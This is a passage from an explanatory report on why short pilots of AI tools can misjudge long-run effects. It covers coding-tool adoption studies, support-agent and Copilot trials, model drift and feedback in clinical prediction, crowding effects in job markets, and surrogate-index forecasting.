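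Code quality got worse on two measures and stayed worse. Warnings from static analysis, which scans code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30%. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to understand, rose by about 42%. A two-month pilot that counted only lines of code would have recorded nearly all of the gain and none of the decline in quality.

Complexity can slow later work because programmers have to understand existing code before they can safely change it. He, Miller and colleagues estimated this effect with a model that relates the lines a project adds in one month to the complexity of its code the month before, while allowing for the project's size and earlier pace. In the model,

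lines added next month ∝ complexity^(−0.72)

A 42% rise in complexity therefore cuts the lines added the next month by about 22%. But in the same model, adopting Cursor multiplies lines added by an estimated 2.8, so a project whose code becomes 42% more complex should still add more than twice as many lines as before. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain, which He, Miller and colleagues consider unlikely.

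The researchers suspect that many developers also stopped using Cursor once the initial excitement faded. Output remained higher in months when someone was still editing the project's Cursor settings. This fits their explanation, although people are also more likely to edit the settings in busy months. If many developers did stop, the burst in output was largely a novelty effect in how much they used the tool, and Cursor may have kept helping those who continued.

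### How reliable is the Cursor result?

The researchers couldn't observe who used Cursor or when, so they dated adoption from the first commit containing a Cursor configuration file, which gives the AI standing instructions for the project. Some developers use Cursor without such a file, and others may add one after weeks of use. The file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but other contributors may never have used it, and developers who give it up rarely delete the file.

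Unobserved reasons for adopting Cursor are a more serious problem. A developer who is about to build a large new feature might install Cursor to help with it. The project's output would jump and then fall back even if Cursor made no difference. Matching on past activity can't remove this bias, because the plan to build the feature doesn't appear in the project's history.

The quality results also depend on the statistical method. Two methods showed clear increases in warnings and complexity. A third, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters, showed small decreases that could easily be due to chance. Its estimates were imprecise because many monthly groups contained fewer than 100 projects. All three showed the early burst of code, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for a lasting loss of quality.

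Part of the loss came from having more code. After allowing for growth in the codebase, He, Miller and colleagues found that Cursor raised complexity by about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings. The study also covers an early period in Cursor's development. Cursor released its autonomous agent in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025. Projects that adopted Cursor before and after the agent's release had similar results, but all of them used much weaker AI models than those available in late 2026.

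### Newer coding agents

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) repeated the analysis with agents such as Claude Code and Devin, which can take a request and submit a complete change for review. They dated adoption from the first change an agent submitted, which is better evidence of use than a configuration file. They also separated projects with no visible history of AI tools from those that had already used an AI code editor.

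| Average change after adopting an agent | No earlier AI tool (401 projects) | AI editor came first (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Static analysis warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

In projects new to AI, lines added more than tripled in the month of adoption and were still well above the comparison group six months later. In projects that already had an AI editor, commits rose briefly, but by month six commits were 35% below and lines added 61% below the levels predicted from the comparison group.

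The second group may already have had most of the benefit that AI could offer. If so, a pilot in a team new to AI would overstate the gain for a team that already uses it. But this group was small, with only 73 comparison projects, and complexity in its projects had begun to rise two months before they first used an agent. Something else was probably changing in these projects, so we can't attribute the whole decline to agents.

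The loss of quality may be avoidable. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed the same projects and checked whether they contained files that set out the team's rules and coding standards for the AI. Among projects new to AI, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and by 27% in those with them. Commits rose by roughly a third in both groups. Teams that write down their standards may also be more careful in general, so adding the files to a careless team's project might help much less.

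### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months and found that their output kept rising for most of a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged each month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

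Output was an estimated 1.51 times its expected level after three months of AI use, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine, so a three-month pilot would have measured only about half of the nine-month gain. These estimates come from a difference-in-differences analysis that used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as the comparison group.

This looks like a learning effect, but developers also got better tools and used them much more. Anthropic released three new models during the period, and the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. He, Agarwal and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of experience from that of better models. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at the level of use in April 2026. Two methods designed for staggered adoption gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. These estimates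 may be too low, because the methods probably attribute some of AI's effect to the calendar date.

The extra output doesn't seem to have come from splitting work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap. This adds to earlier evidence that people approve more AI-written code with less comment as they gain experience, although here a shortage of reviewers could explain much of the change.

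The company didn't have to undo changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the study didn't measure complexity, so the code could have become harder to maintain, as in the Cursor projects. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the increase was 12%, which could be chance. This may help explain why METR's early-2025 trial, in which developers worked on mature projects, found that AI slowed them down.

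### Customer support agents

The best-known study of AI at work, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), found a gain that appeared almost at once and lasted. It covered 5,172 support agents for a software company, 1,636 of whom received a tool that suggested replies during customer chats. The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Because training sessions and licences were limited, colleagues in the same team started at different times, which let the researchers compare those who had the tool with those still waiting.

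Agents with the tool resolved 15% more customer problems per hour. The gain was already large in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed level. The study has very few observations beyond five months, so it can't show whether the gain lasted a year.

The company had also run a small pilot in August 2020, giving the tool to 22 agents. Their gains were similar to those in the full rollout. Because the records don't identify the pilot's original control group, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the 22 agents with other agents who didn't yet have the tool. Even so, this is a rare case in which researchers could check a pilot's results against what followed.

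The gains varied widely between agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents with the tool reached 2.5 resolutions per hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. The company's long-run gain could therefore depend on how many of its agents are new. Support centres lose an estimated 60% of their agents each year, which would keep the gain high. But the tool also made newer agents less likely to leave, so over time the company might have fewer beginners for it to help.

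### What happened when the support tool failed

Technical faults sometimes stopped the suggestions for minutes or hours. These outages served as an accidental withdrawal test, which measures how people perform without the AI after they have used it for a while. If agents had come to depend on the tool, their chats during an outage should have taken longer than chats did before they had it.

Agents seemed to have learned from the AI tool. During outages, when it gave no suggestions, agents in their first month with the tool handled chats little faster than they had before receiving it. After three months, they were clearly faster during outages. This improvement occurred only among agents who had followed the AI's advice closely from the start, while those who had often ignored it were no faster during outages than before they had the tool.

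The result is encouraging but imprecise. Compared with before the tool arrived, chats were 10% to 15% shorter when it was working and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. Agents are unlikely to work better without help than with it, so the chats during outages were probably easier or different in some other way. Agents who followed the tool's advice may also have been quicker learners to begin with.

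The contrast with the Polish doctors, who found fewer polyps unaided after AI was introduced, could come from differences between the tools. The support tool had learned from the company's best agents and showed others what to say, so they could remember good replies and reuse them. A box around a polyp shows a doctor where to look in one patient, but may teach an expert little about finding the next polyp. The support agents were also less experienced on average and had more to learn.

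### Microsoft Copilot in large firms

Most office work is harder to measure than customer support, because people divide their time between many tasks. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can summarise emails and meetings and draft documents. The experiment lasted six months at each firm, between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, but random assignment and automatic activity records left less room for bias than a survey would.

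Workers who received Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those who didn't. Many barely used it, so Dillon and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who used it in at least half of the weeks. These regular users saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the 11.7 hours that workers had previously spent on email. This estimate assumes that occasional users saved nothing. If they also saved time, the figure for regular users is too high.

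Regular users also finished documents 5% to 25% faster, though the evidence for this is weaker. They didn't write significantly more documents or spend less time in meetings, even though people used Copilot most in meetings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can decide on their own to handle email differently, but need their coworkers' agreement to change meetings.

The average for meetings may also hide opposite changes at different firms. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose. Automatic summaries let people skip some meetings but also make meetings more useful, so some teams may hold more of them.

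The share of workers using Copilot peaked at 55% in the first week, then fell and levelled off at about 37% in the last two months. Curiosity and introductory training probably explain much of the early peak. A one-month pilot would have overestimated how many workers would keep using Copilot.

Even six months may be too short for teams to reorganise their work, and the experiment's design also made such changes unlikely. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. A team can't easily replace a weekly meeting with AI summaries if most members don't have the AI. Running the same experiment for two years wouldn't have shown what happens when everyone has Copilot.

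### Do individual gains reach pay and output?

The effects on pay and working hours appear small so far. Dillon and colleagues cite two studies by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. The first found that 41% of Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. The follow-up, published in 2025, found no measurable effect of chatbots on workers' earnings or hours.

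The chatbots may still have saved time. The average saving in the Copilot experiment, 1.3 hours, is about 3% of a 40-hour week. It would affect pay only if the worker used that time to produce more and the employer noticed and gave them a raise. That could take years, and much of the value could go to the employer or its customers instead. The Danish result is evidence against large early effects, but it predates the coding agents of 2026.

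Workers may also keep the saved time for themselves. Suh and Oh, two Bank of Korea economists, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average. The correlation between the time workers saved and the change in their output was 0.008, essentially zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the benefit as leisure during working hours.

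The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose AI lets two people each write a report in one hour instead of two. One still writes a single report and saves an hour, while the other uses that hour to write a second report. Their productivity rose equally, but the one who saved more time had the smaller rise in output. A survey could therefore find no correlation even if many workers turned their gains into output. Inaccurate answers would also push the correlation towards zero, and people can't easily recall how much they produced before they had AI. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether workers will keep the free time or their employers will eventually fill it.

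In other workplaces, people seem to work more after adopting AI. At the software company that aimed to double its output, the average developer's active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain in output. Developers who submit more changes also leave more timestamped records, so the real increase in working days may be smaller. The doubling of reviewers' load also suggests that work became more intense. These developers had a public target, which gave them a strong reason to use the time they saved to submit more pull requests, while many of the Korean workers may have had no such reason.

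Individual output can also increase more than what reaches customers. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a study by Demirer and colleagues, who tracked the effects of AI coding tools from commits to finished software. The tools increased commits more than they increased projects and releases. More new applications appeared in software marketplaces, but people's total use of applications didn't rise to match. Some of the new software may have very few users, or may replace software people already used.

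### Can we trust what workers report?

Surveys usually find larger gains than experiments do. In the survey of 349 technical workers described earlier, the median respondent reported creating about twice as much value with AI in March 2026. Respondents estimated 1.3 times as much for March 2025 and predicted 2.5 times as much for March 2027. The 2025 estimate relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a forecast, so these numbers are not firm evidence of steady growth.

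METR, which ran the survey, gives several reasons to doubt the size of the gains. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group surveyed. They know how much developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated AI's benefit, which may make them better judges of AI's effect or may have made them too sceptical.

METR also examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public examples of the work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. These seven gave the most extreme answers, so their cases are weak evidence about the median respondent.

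The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. But nobody had to pay, and some people named amounts larger than their whole salary. METR would like to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with what they later report. That would reveal inconsistent answers, but it would miss errors that people repeat in both surveys.

### Why the studies disagree

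| Study | Unit | Follow-up after adoption | Outcome | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He, Miller and colleagues | Project | About 6 months | Lines of code added | Large gain, gone after 2 months |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Project | 6 months | Lines of code added | Lasted only in projects new to AI |
| He, Agarwal and colleagues | Developer | 9 months | Pull requests | Gain grew |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Worker | About 5 months | Problems resolved per hour | Gain held steady |
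| Dillon and colleagues | Worker | 6 months | Time spent on email and other tasks | Use fell by a third, then levelled off |

The length of follow-up can't explain the conflict, because after the same length of time the gain from Cursor had vanished, while the support agents' gain was steady and the company developers' was still growing. A more likely explanation is that some groups kept using their tool and others didn't. The support tool showed agents suggestions during their chats, and agents followed more of these suggestions over time. The company's developers had unlimited access and a target to meet, and their use rose steeply. Volunteers on open-source projects could stop using Cursor whenever it annoyed them. A pilot that records how much people use a tool each week can at least show whether a fading benefit comes from falling use.

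The type of work probably also affects whether problems appear later. A support agent's clumsy reply to one customer rarely makes the next customer's problem harder to solve. Programmers, however, build on the code they wrote last month, so poor work can slow them down later. We therefore expect delayed problems more often in software, research or record-keeping than in work made up of separate short tasks.

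Whether a study measures one task or the whole product explains much of the remaining gap between large gains for individuals and small ones for the economy. If coding is 30% of the work of releasing a product, and AI doubles the speed of coding, the release takes only 15% less work. A pilot that timed only the coding would report a 50% saving. Both figures would be correct, and running the pilot for another year would not change them.

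## What changes in the tool and its surroundings after the pilot?

A pilot's result can go out of date even if users never change how they work. The vendor may replace the software, and a hospital's patients or a company's customers may change. A tool can also alter the data it is later trained on, and once many people have it, others change their behavior in response.

### New versions of the tool

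Developers replace AI models faster than researchers can finish trials of them. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 medical papers on the kind of AI behind chatbots. They report that a new model family replaces the last every six to nine months, while a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial was published. In 62% of the trials, the model belonged to a family with no new release since 2023.

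Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute studies' use of outdated models more to researchers' choice of model than to the length of trials. Among papers on model families that developers were still updating, randomised trials were no further behind the newest models than other studies were. But there were only 22 such trials. The analysis also assumed that each study used the newest release in the family available at publication, so a slow trial of an early GPT-4 release would appear as up to date as a quick test of the latest one.

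Other evidence does suggest that choice matters. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, found that the models in the median paper were already weaker than the best public one when tested. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so readers could easily mistake a result about an old model for one about current models.

An old result can be wrong in either direction. METR's estimate for software developers went from a slowdown to a probable speedup within about a year. Readers also can't always tell which model a result describes. Half of the randomised trials that named a model gave no version in the title or abstract, though some may have given it in the full text. Even a product's name may not be enough to identify the model tested. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that OpenAI hadn't released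 benchmark results for every update to its models.

### Studies of a tool that keeps changing

A long study can let the tool change as it would in ordinary use, but its result is then harder to interpret. Suppose a company runs a year-long trial, and the vendor releases a new version every four months. The three versions save 2%, 5% and 8% of working time, so the trial finds an average saving of 5%. A department that adopts the tool afterwards will get the third version or a later one, so the 5% average is not an estimate of the time it will save.

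The third version's 8% may not apply to that department either. The trial's users had eight months of practice with earlier versions, while the new department has none. Sigerson and colleagues describe such a trial as measuring the effect of a sequence of interventions. It compares people who had versions 1, 2 and 3 in turn with people who had no tool, but the new department needs to know how starting with version 3 compares with having no tool. The company could find out by giving some of the control group the tool when version 3 arrives. Separating the long-run effects of individual updates is still an open problem.

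Some tools change without further development because they keep learning from the data they collect. If the two arms of a trial share these data, each arm can influence the other. If researchers keep the data separate, the pilot version learns from fewer people than it would after launch, so it may behave differently from the launched version.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest treating the model as a replaceable part of the trial, so that a hospital tests the policy of giving doctors the current version of an AI assistant, whatever that is. This is closer to what most hospitals buy, although next year's updates may help more or less than last year's did.

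### Patients and records change

A tool's accuracy can drift even if its software stays the same. Researchers check two kinds of accuracy in a model that predicts risk. Discrimination is how well the model gives higher scores to people who fall ill than to those who don't. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% fall ill.

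In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from records of admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested them on the next nine years of admissions. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they overpredicted that risk. The error grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the machine-learning models.

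*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the rate of kidney injury in these hospitals fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting the old average would overstate the risk by about a quarter. The same review describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Early in a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, EuroSCORE predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%. An average hospital that judged itself against EuroSCORE would by then have appeared to be preventing almost two thirds of expected deaths.

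A hospital can miss this kind of drift if it monitors only discrimination. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. Its discrimination score rose slightly, from 0.860 in the training data to 0.875 in the later years (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But its average daily error rose from 0.04 beds to 7.42. The 0.04 is too low a baseline because it was measured on the data used to build the model. Most of the deterioration occurred between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic, which no one running a pilot in 2018 could have anticipated.

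Changes in definitions can have a similar effect. International guidelines redefined sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in 2016. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. A trial running at the time would have had to change its outcome measure halfway through or finish with one that doctors no longer used.

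Drift can start suddenly. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four types of model on 32 datasets on weather, hospital waits, flight delays and share prices. The researchers trained each model on a year of data and measured how its error changed as it aged. Performance got worse in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though they had chosen data without abrupt changes. One neural network was accurate for a year before it began to fail, while a simpler model stayed accurate on the same data. The 91% figure may not hold for AI tools in general, because 26 of the 32 datasets covered flight delays or share prices, and many probably moved together.

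### When a model changes its own data

A model that works well can spoil the data used to train its successor. Suppose 1,000 intensive care patients have a warning sign in their blood tests, and 30% of them would die with ordinary care. A model learns this from old records and gives each of them a 30% risk. The hospital sends doctors an alert whenever the risk is above 20%. Doctors act on 80% of the alerts, and acting on one halves the patient's risk of death. The death rate among these patients becomes

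30% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 18%

The alerts have saved 120 lives, but in the new records only 18% of patients with the warning sign die, as if the sign had become less dangerous. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will estimate such patients' risk at 18%, which is too low to trigger an alert. Doctors will go back to ordinary care, and the death rate will return to 30%. The next retraining could then switch the alerts back on.

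More effective alerts make the new records more misleading. If doctors acted on every alert and prevented 80% of the deaths, the records would show a death rate of 6%. An auditor could also mistake the alerts' success for drift. Before retraining, the model predicts that 30% of these patients will die and only 18% do, so it appears to overpredict. The kidney models that Davis and colleagues tested ran only on old records, so they couldn't have caused their own overprediction in this way.

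Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this problem with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the models and how well the resulting treatment worked. In the first two scenarios below, they set the model to identify 90% of the patients who died and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classifies as low-risk.

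| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital retrains a model that predicts deaths once, after using it | Specificity falls by 9% to 39% |
| Hospital builds that model after it has started using one for kidney injury | Specificity falls by 8% to 15% |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

In the second scenario, a model can perform worse even if nobody has used it before. Doctors who use the kidney model prevent some injuries and therefore some deaths, so the records no longer reflect how dangerous those patients' condition would have been without the kidney model.

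These results come from simulations, and their ranges are wide because they depend heavily on doctors' behaviour, which a hospital rarely knows in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. In the emergency bed study, by contrast, retraining every six months raised the discrimination score from 0.875 to 0.893. That model ran only on past records and couldn't affect anyone's care, so retraining corrected for drift without creating feedback.

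Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to record when doctors use a model. In the example above, analysts could then look separately at the patients whose alerts doctors ignored. That would help only if those patients resembled the others, but doctors may well ignore alerts for the patients who look healthiest.

### When everyone has the tool

Some tools help their users compete for something scarce. Suppose 50 people apply for one job, and an AI tool that improves applications makes each user twice as likely as each non-user to get the job. If *m* applicants have the tool, a user's chance is 2/(50 + *m*) and a non-user's is 1/(50 + *m*).

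| Applicants with the tool | Chance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 25 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 49 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 2.0% | – |

A randomised trial that gave the tool to one applicant per job would correctly find that it doubled the user's chance of getting the job. Giving the tool to everyone would not double everyone's chance, because there is still only one job. The usual analysis of a trial assumes that one person's result doesn't depend on who else has the tool. When 49 of the 50 applicants have it, users still do twice as well as the one non-user, but only because the non-user's chance has halved.

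Employers can also change how they judge applications once a tool becomes common. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term jobs. In April 2023, the site gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job. In the two job categories studied, web programming in PHP and internet marketing, subscribers used the tool for 16.8% of all letters in the five months after its launch.

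Before the launch, employers were more likely to contact applicants whose cover letters closely matched the job description. After the launch, this advantage fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. An applicant who used AI to tailor letters before the launch could therefore have had an advantage that was much smaller a month later. The share of jobs filled didn't noticeably change, so if the tool's users got more jobs, other applicants probably got fewer.

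The advantage of tailoring fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Employers seem to have trusted tailored letters less in general, and they gave more weight to applicants' past work on the site. Some of the other letters may also have been written with GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month before the site launched its tool, so the tool may not explain all of the change in employers' behaviour.

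Cui and colleagues also estimate that access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback by 5.2%, from 7.4% to about 7.8%, but this result is not robust. It compares workers with and without access after the launch, when employers had already begun to discount tailored letters. A small randomised trial before the launch would have missed this discounting, because too few applicants would have had the tool for employers to notice.

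Financial markets offer a similar but weaker example. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested a strategy of buying shares when GPT-4 judged a headline to be good news and betting against them when it judged the news bad. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. This is what we would expect if more traders were using AI to read the news, though Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence only suggestive. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain most of the drop between 2021 and 2022.

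Researchers can measure such effects by varying how many people in a market get the help. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, did this for a French programme, unrelated to AI, that helped young graduates find work. In each of 235 local labour markets, they offered the programme to a randomly chosen share of eligible job seekers (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains didn't last and came partly at the expense of job seekers who weren't offered help, so Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

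People who never use an AI tool may also face higher prices because of it. Some sellers advertise a low price and make their money from fees added later. If AI shopping assistants help their users avoid those fees, sellers may raise the advertised price for everyone. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) finds that, in a simulated market, the effect depends on how sellers set prices. When a pricing tool set the fees, the fees disappeared and even customers without an assistant benefited.

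Wider use can also increase a tool's benefits. For example, Copilot may not change how a team runs its meetings until most members have it.

### Which changes call for longer studies?

A pilot that ends before the hospital first retrains the model can't detect the feedback problem, so the study should continue through at least one retraining and long enough afterwards to measure the new model's effect on patients.

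A longer pilot can still miss drift. The neural network that failed after a year would have passed a twelve-month trial, and EuroSCORE's error grew over a decade. Few organisations can wait that long to decide, so it is more practical to keep monitoring the tool after rollout.

Frequent new versions make long studies less useful for measuring how well a particular tool performs. If a new model family arrives every six to nine months, a two-year trial of one model will end two to four families behind. Long studies can still help us learn about users. A doctor who has stopped checking one version's notes may not start again when the next version arrives, and an update won't restore a skill the doctor lost while using the earlier version.

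Effects of scale depend more on how many people have the tool than on how long they have had it. On Freelancer.com, employers began to discount tailored letters within a month of the tool's launch. A five-year study of 50 users among the site's hundreds of thousands of bidders wouldn't have revealed this, but a two-month study might have if it had given the tool to most applicants in some job categories and to none in others.

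## Can long-run effects be predicted from short-run data?

An organisation that can't wait years for a result can try to forecast it. Cancer researchers do this when they measure whether a drug shrinks tumours instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Tumour size is a surrogate, a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term outcome. To make the forecast, researchers have to learn how the surrogate and the outcome are linked from people they have already followed for longer. The forecast goes wrong if the treatment changes the surrogate without changing the outcome, or changes the outcome in a way that doesn't affect the surrogate.

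### How a surrogate index works

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for combining several surrogates into one forecast. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from the pilot and records who got the tool and people's short-run outcomes. The second records both short-run measures and long-run outcomes for a different group of people, and it doesn't need to include who had the tool.

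The analyst uses the second dataset to estimate the average long-run outcome for people with each combination of short-run results. This estimate is called the surrogate index. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the pilot. The predicted long-run effect is the average index for people with the tool minus the average for people without it.

Suppose a company finds from past records that 60% of people who still use a tool at week 8 also use it after a year, compared with 10% of everyone else. In a new pilot, a redesign of the tool raises week-8 use from 40% to 50%. The predicted use after a year is

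without the redesign: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

with the redesign: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

The company would therefore expect the redesign to add 5 percentage points to use after a year, half of the gain at week 8.

But suppose the company raised week-8 use by sending reminders. The people who opened the tool only because of a reminder may like it no more than before, and just 10% of them may still use it after a year. Use after a year would then be 30%, the same as without the reminders. The prediction would fail because the 60% figure came from people who used the tool at week 8 by choice.

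### What the method assumes

To state the assumptions precisely, let *W* be whether a person got the tool, *S* the short-run measures, *Y* the long-run outcome, *X* the person's characteristics before the pilot, and *P* which of the two datasets the person is in. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same".

Unconfoundedness means that, among similar people in the pilot, getting the tool has nothing to do with how well they would have done with or without it:

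*W* ⊥ (*S*(0), *S*(1), *Y*(0), *Y*(1)) | *X*

Here *S*(1) and *Y*(1) are a person's results with the tool, and *S*(0) and *Y*(0) are their results without it. Random assignment guarantees this.

Surrogacy means that the short-run measures carry the tool's whole effect. Once we know a pilot participant's short-run results, knowing whether they had the tool tells us nothing more about their long-run outcome:

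*W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*

Comparability means that the same short-run results lead to the same long-run outcomes in both datasets:

*P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*

Random assignment doesn't guarantee surrogacy or comparability. Surrogacy fails if the tool affects the outcome other than through the surrogate, for example by gradually eroding a skill that the pilot didn't measure. It also fails if something unmeasured affects both the surrogate and the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to solve this second problem. In the reminder example, the unmeasured factor is enthusiasm. Enthusiastic people use the tool both at week 8 and after a year, and the reminders add less enthusiastic people to the week-8 users. So only 50% of the week-8 users who got reminders would still use the tool after a year, compared with 60% of those who got none.

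The company couldn't discover this from its two datasets, because neither records reminders, week-8 use and use after a year for the same person. Measuring more short-run outcomes can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that uses clicks to predict sales. Clicks may predict sales well for informative adverts but badly for clickbait, so the advertiser should also measure how long people stay on the website. Similarly, the company could count how often people open the tool without a reminder.

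### When the surrogate improves but the outcome gets worse

Suppose the reminders also annoy people who were already using the tool, so that only 50% of them continue for a year instead of 60%. Use after a year is then

0.4 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% + 0.5 × 10% = 26%

The reminders raise week-8 use by 10 points but lower use after a year by 4 points. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is normally associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse.

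The best-known example, described in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, is a heart drug that was approved because it reduced abnormal heart rhythms, which are associated with deaths from heart disease. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of such deaths. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a measure can predict survival well even when a treatment's effect on that measure doesn't predict its effect on survival. One reason is that the treatment may also harm patients directly, for example through long-term toxicity that can be fatal.

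A short-run measure is better justified as a surrogate for a long-run outcome if earlier treatments of the same kind that improved the measure also improved the outcome. A strong correlation between the two in past data is not enough.

### A test on a job-training programme

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. Researchers had randomly assigned participants and followed them for nine years, so the index's estimate could be compared with the true long-run effect. In Riverside County, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

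To see whether early data could have predicted this, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results. They built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, using early employment, earnings and welfare receipt as surrogates. They then applied it to the 5,445 people in the Riverside trial.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Forecast from the index |
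|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| **True nine-year effect** | **6.4** | **6.4** |

After six quarters, the index's estimate was almost exactly right, while the average effect up to that point was nearly twice the true one. The programme's effect faded over time, and the index reflected this because early employment in the other counties only partly predicted later employment.

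With just one or two quarters of data, however, the index did worse than the simple average. The one-quarter forecast also looked precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.7 points, far below 6.4. Sigerson and colleagues warn that the interval can be narrow even when the surrogates miss most of the effect, because it reflects only chance error. An organisation without long-run data wouldn't know whether its pilot was at the equivalent of quarter one or quarter six.

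Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions, because they had the full data. With six quarters of surrogates, they found no sign that surrogacy failed. Comparability did fail, because people in Riverside had an employment rate about 1.1 percentage points lower over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record. The forecast could still be accurate, because a difference that is the same in both arms of the trial cancels out when the analyst subtracts one arm's result from the other's, but a difference that mainly affected people who found work early would not.

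The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without the comparability assumption, the range is from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise. In either case, the data alone can't show whether the programme raised employment.

Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-run effects in earlier studies. A library for AI would first need more long-term studies of AI tools.

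### What online platforms have found

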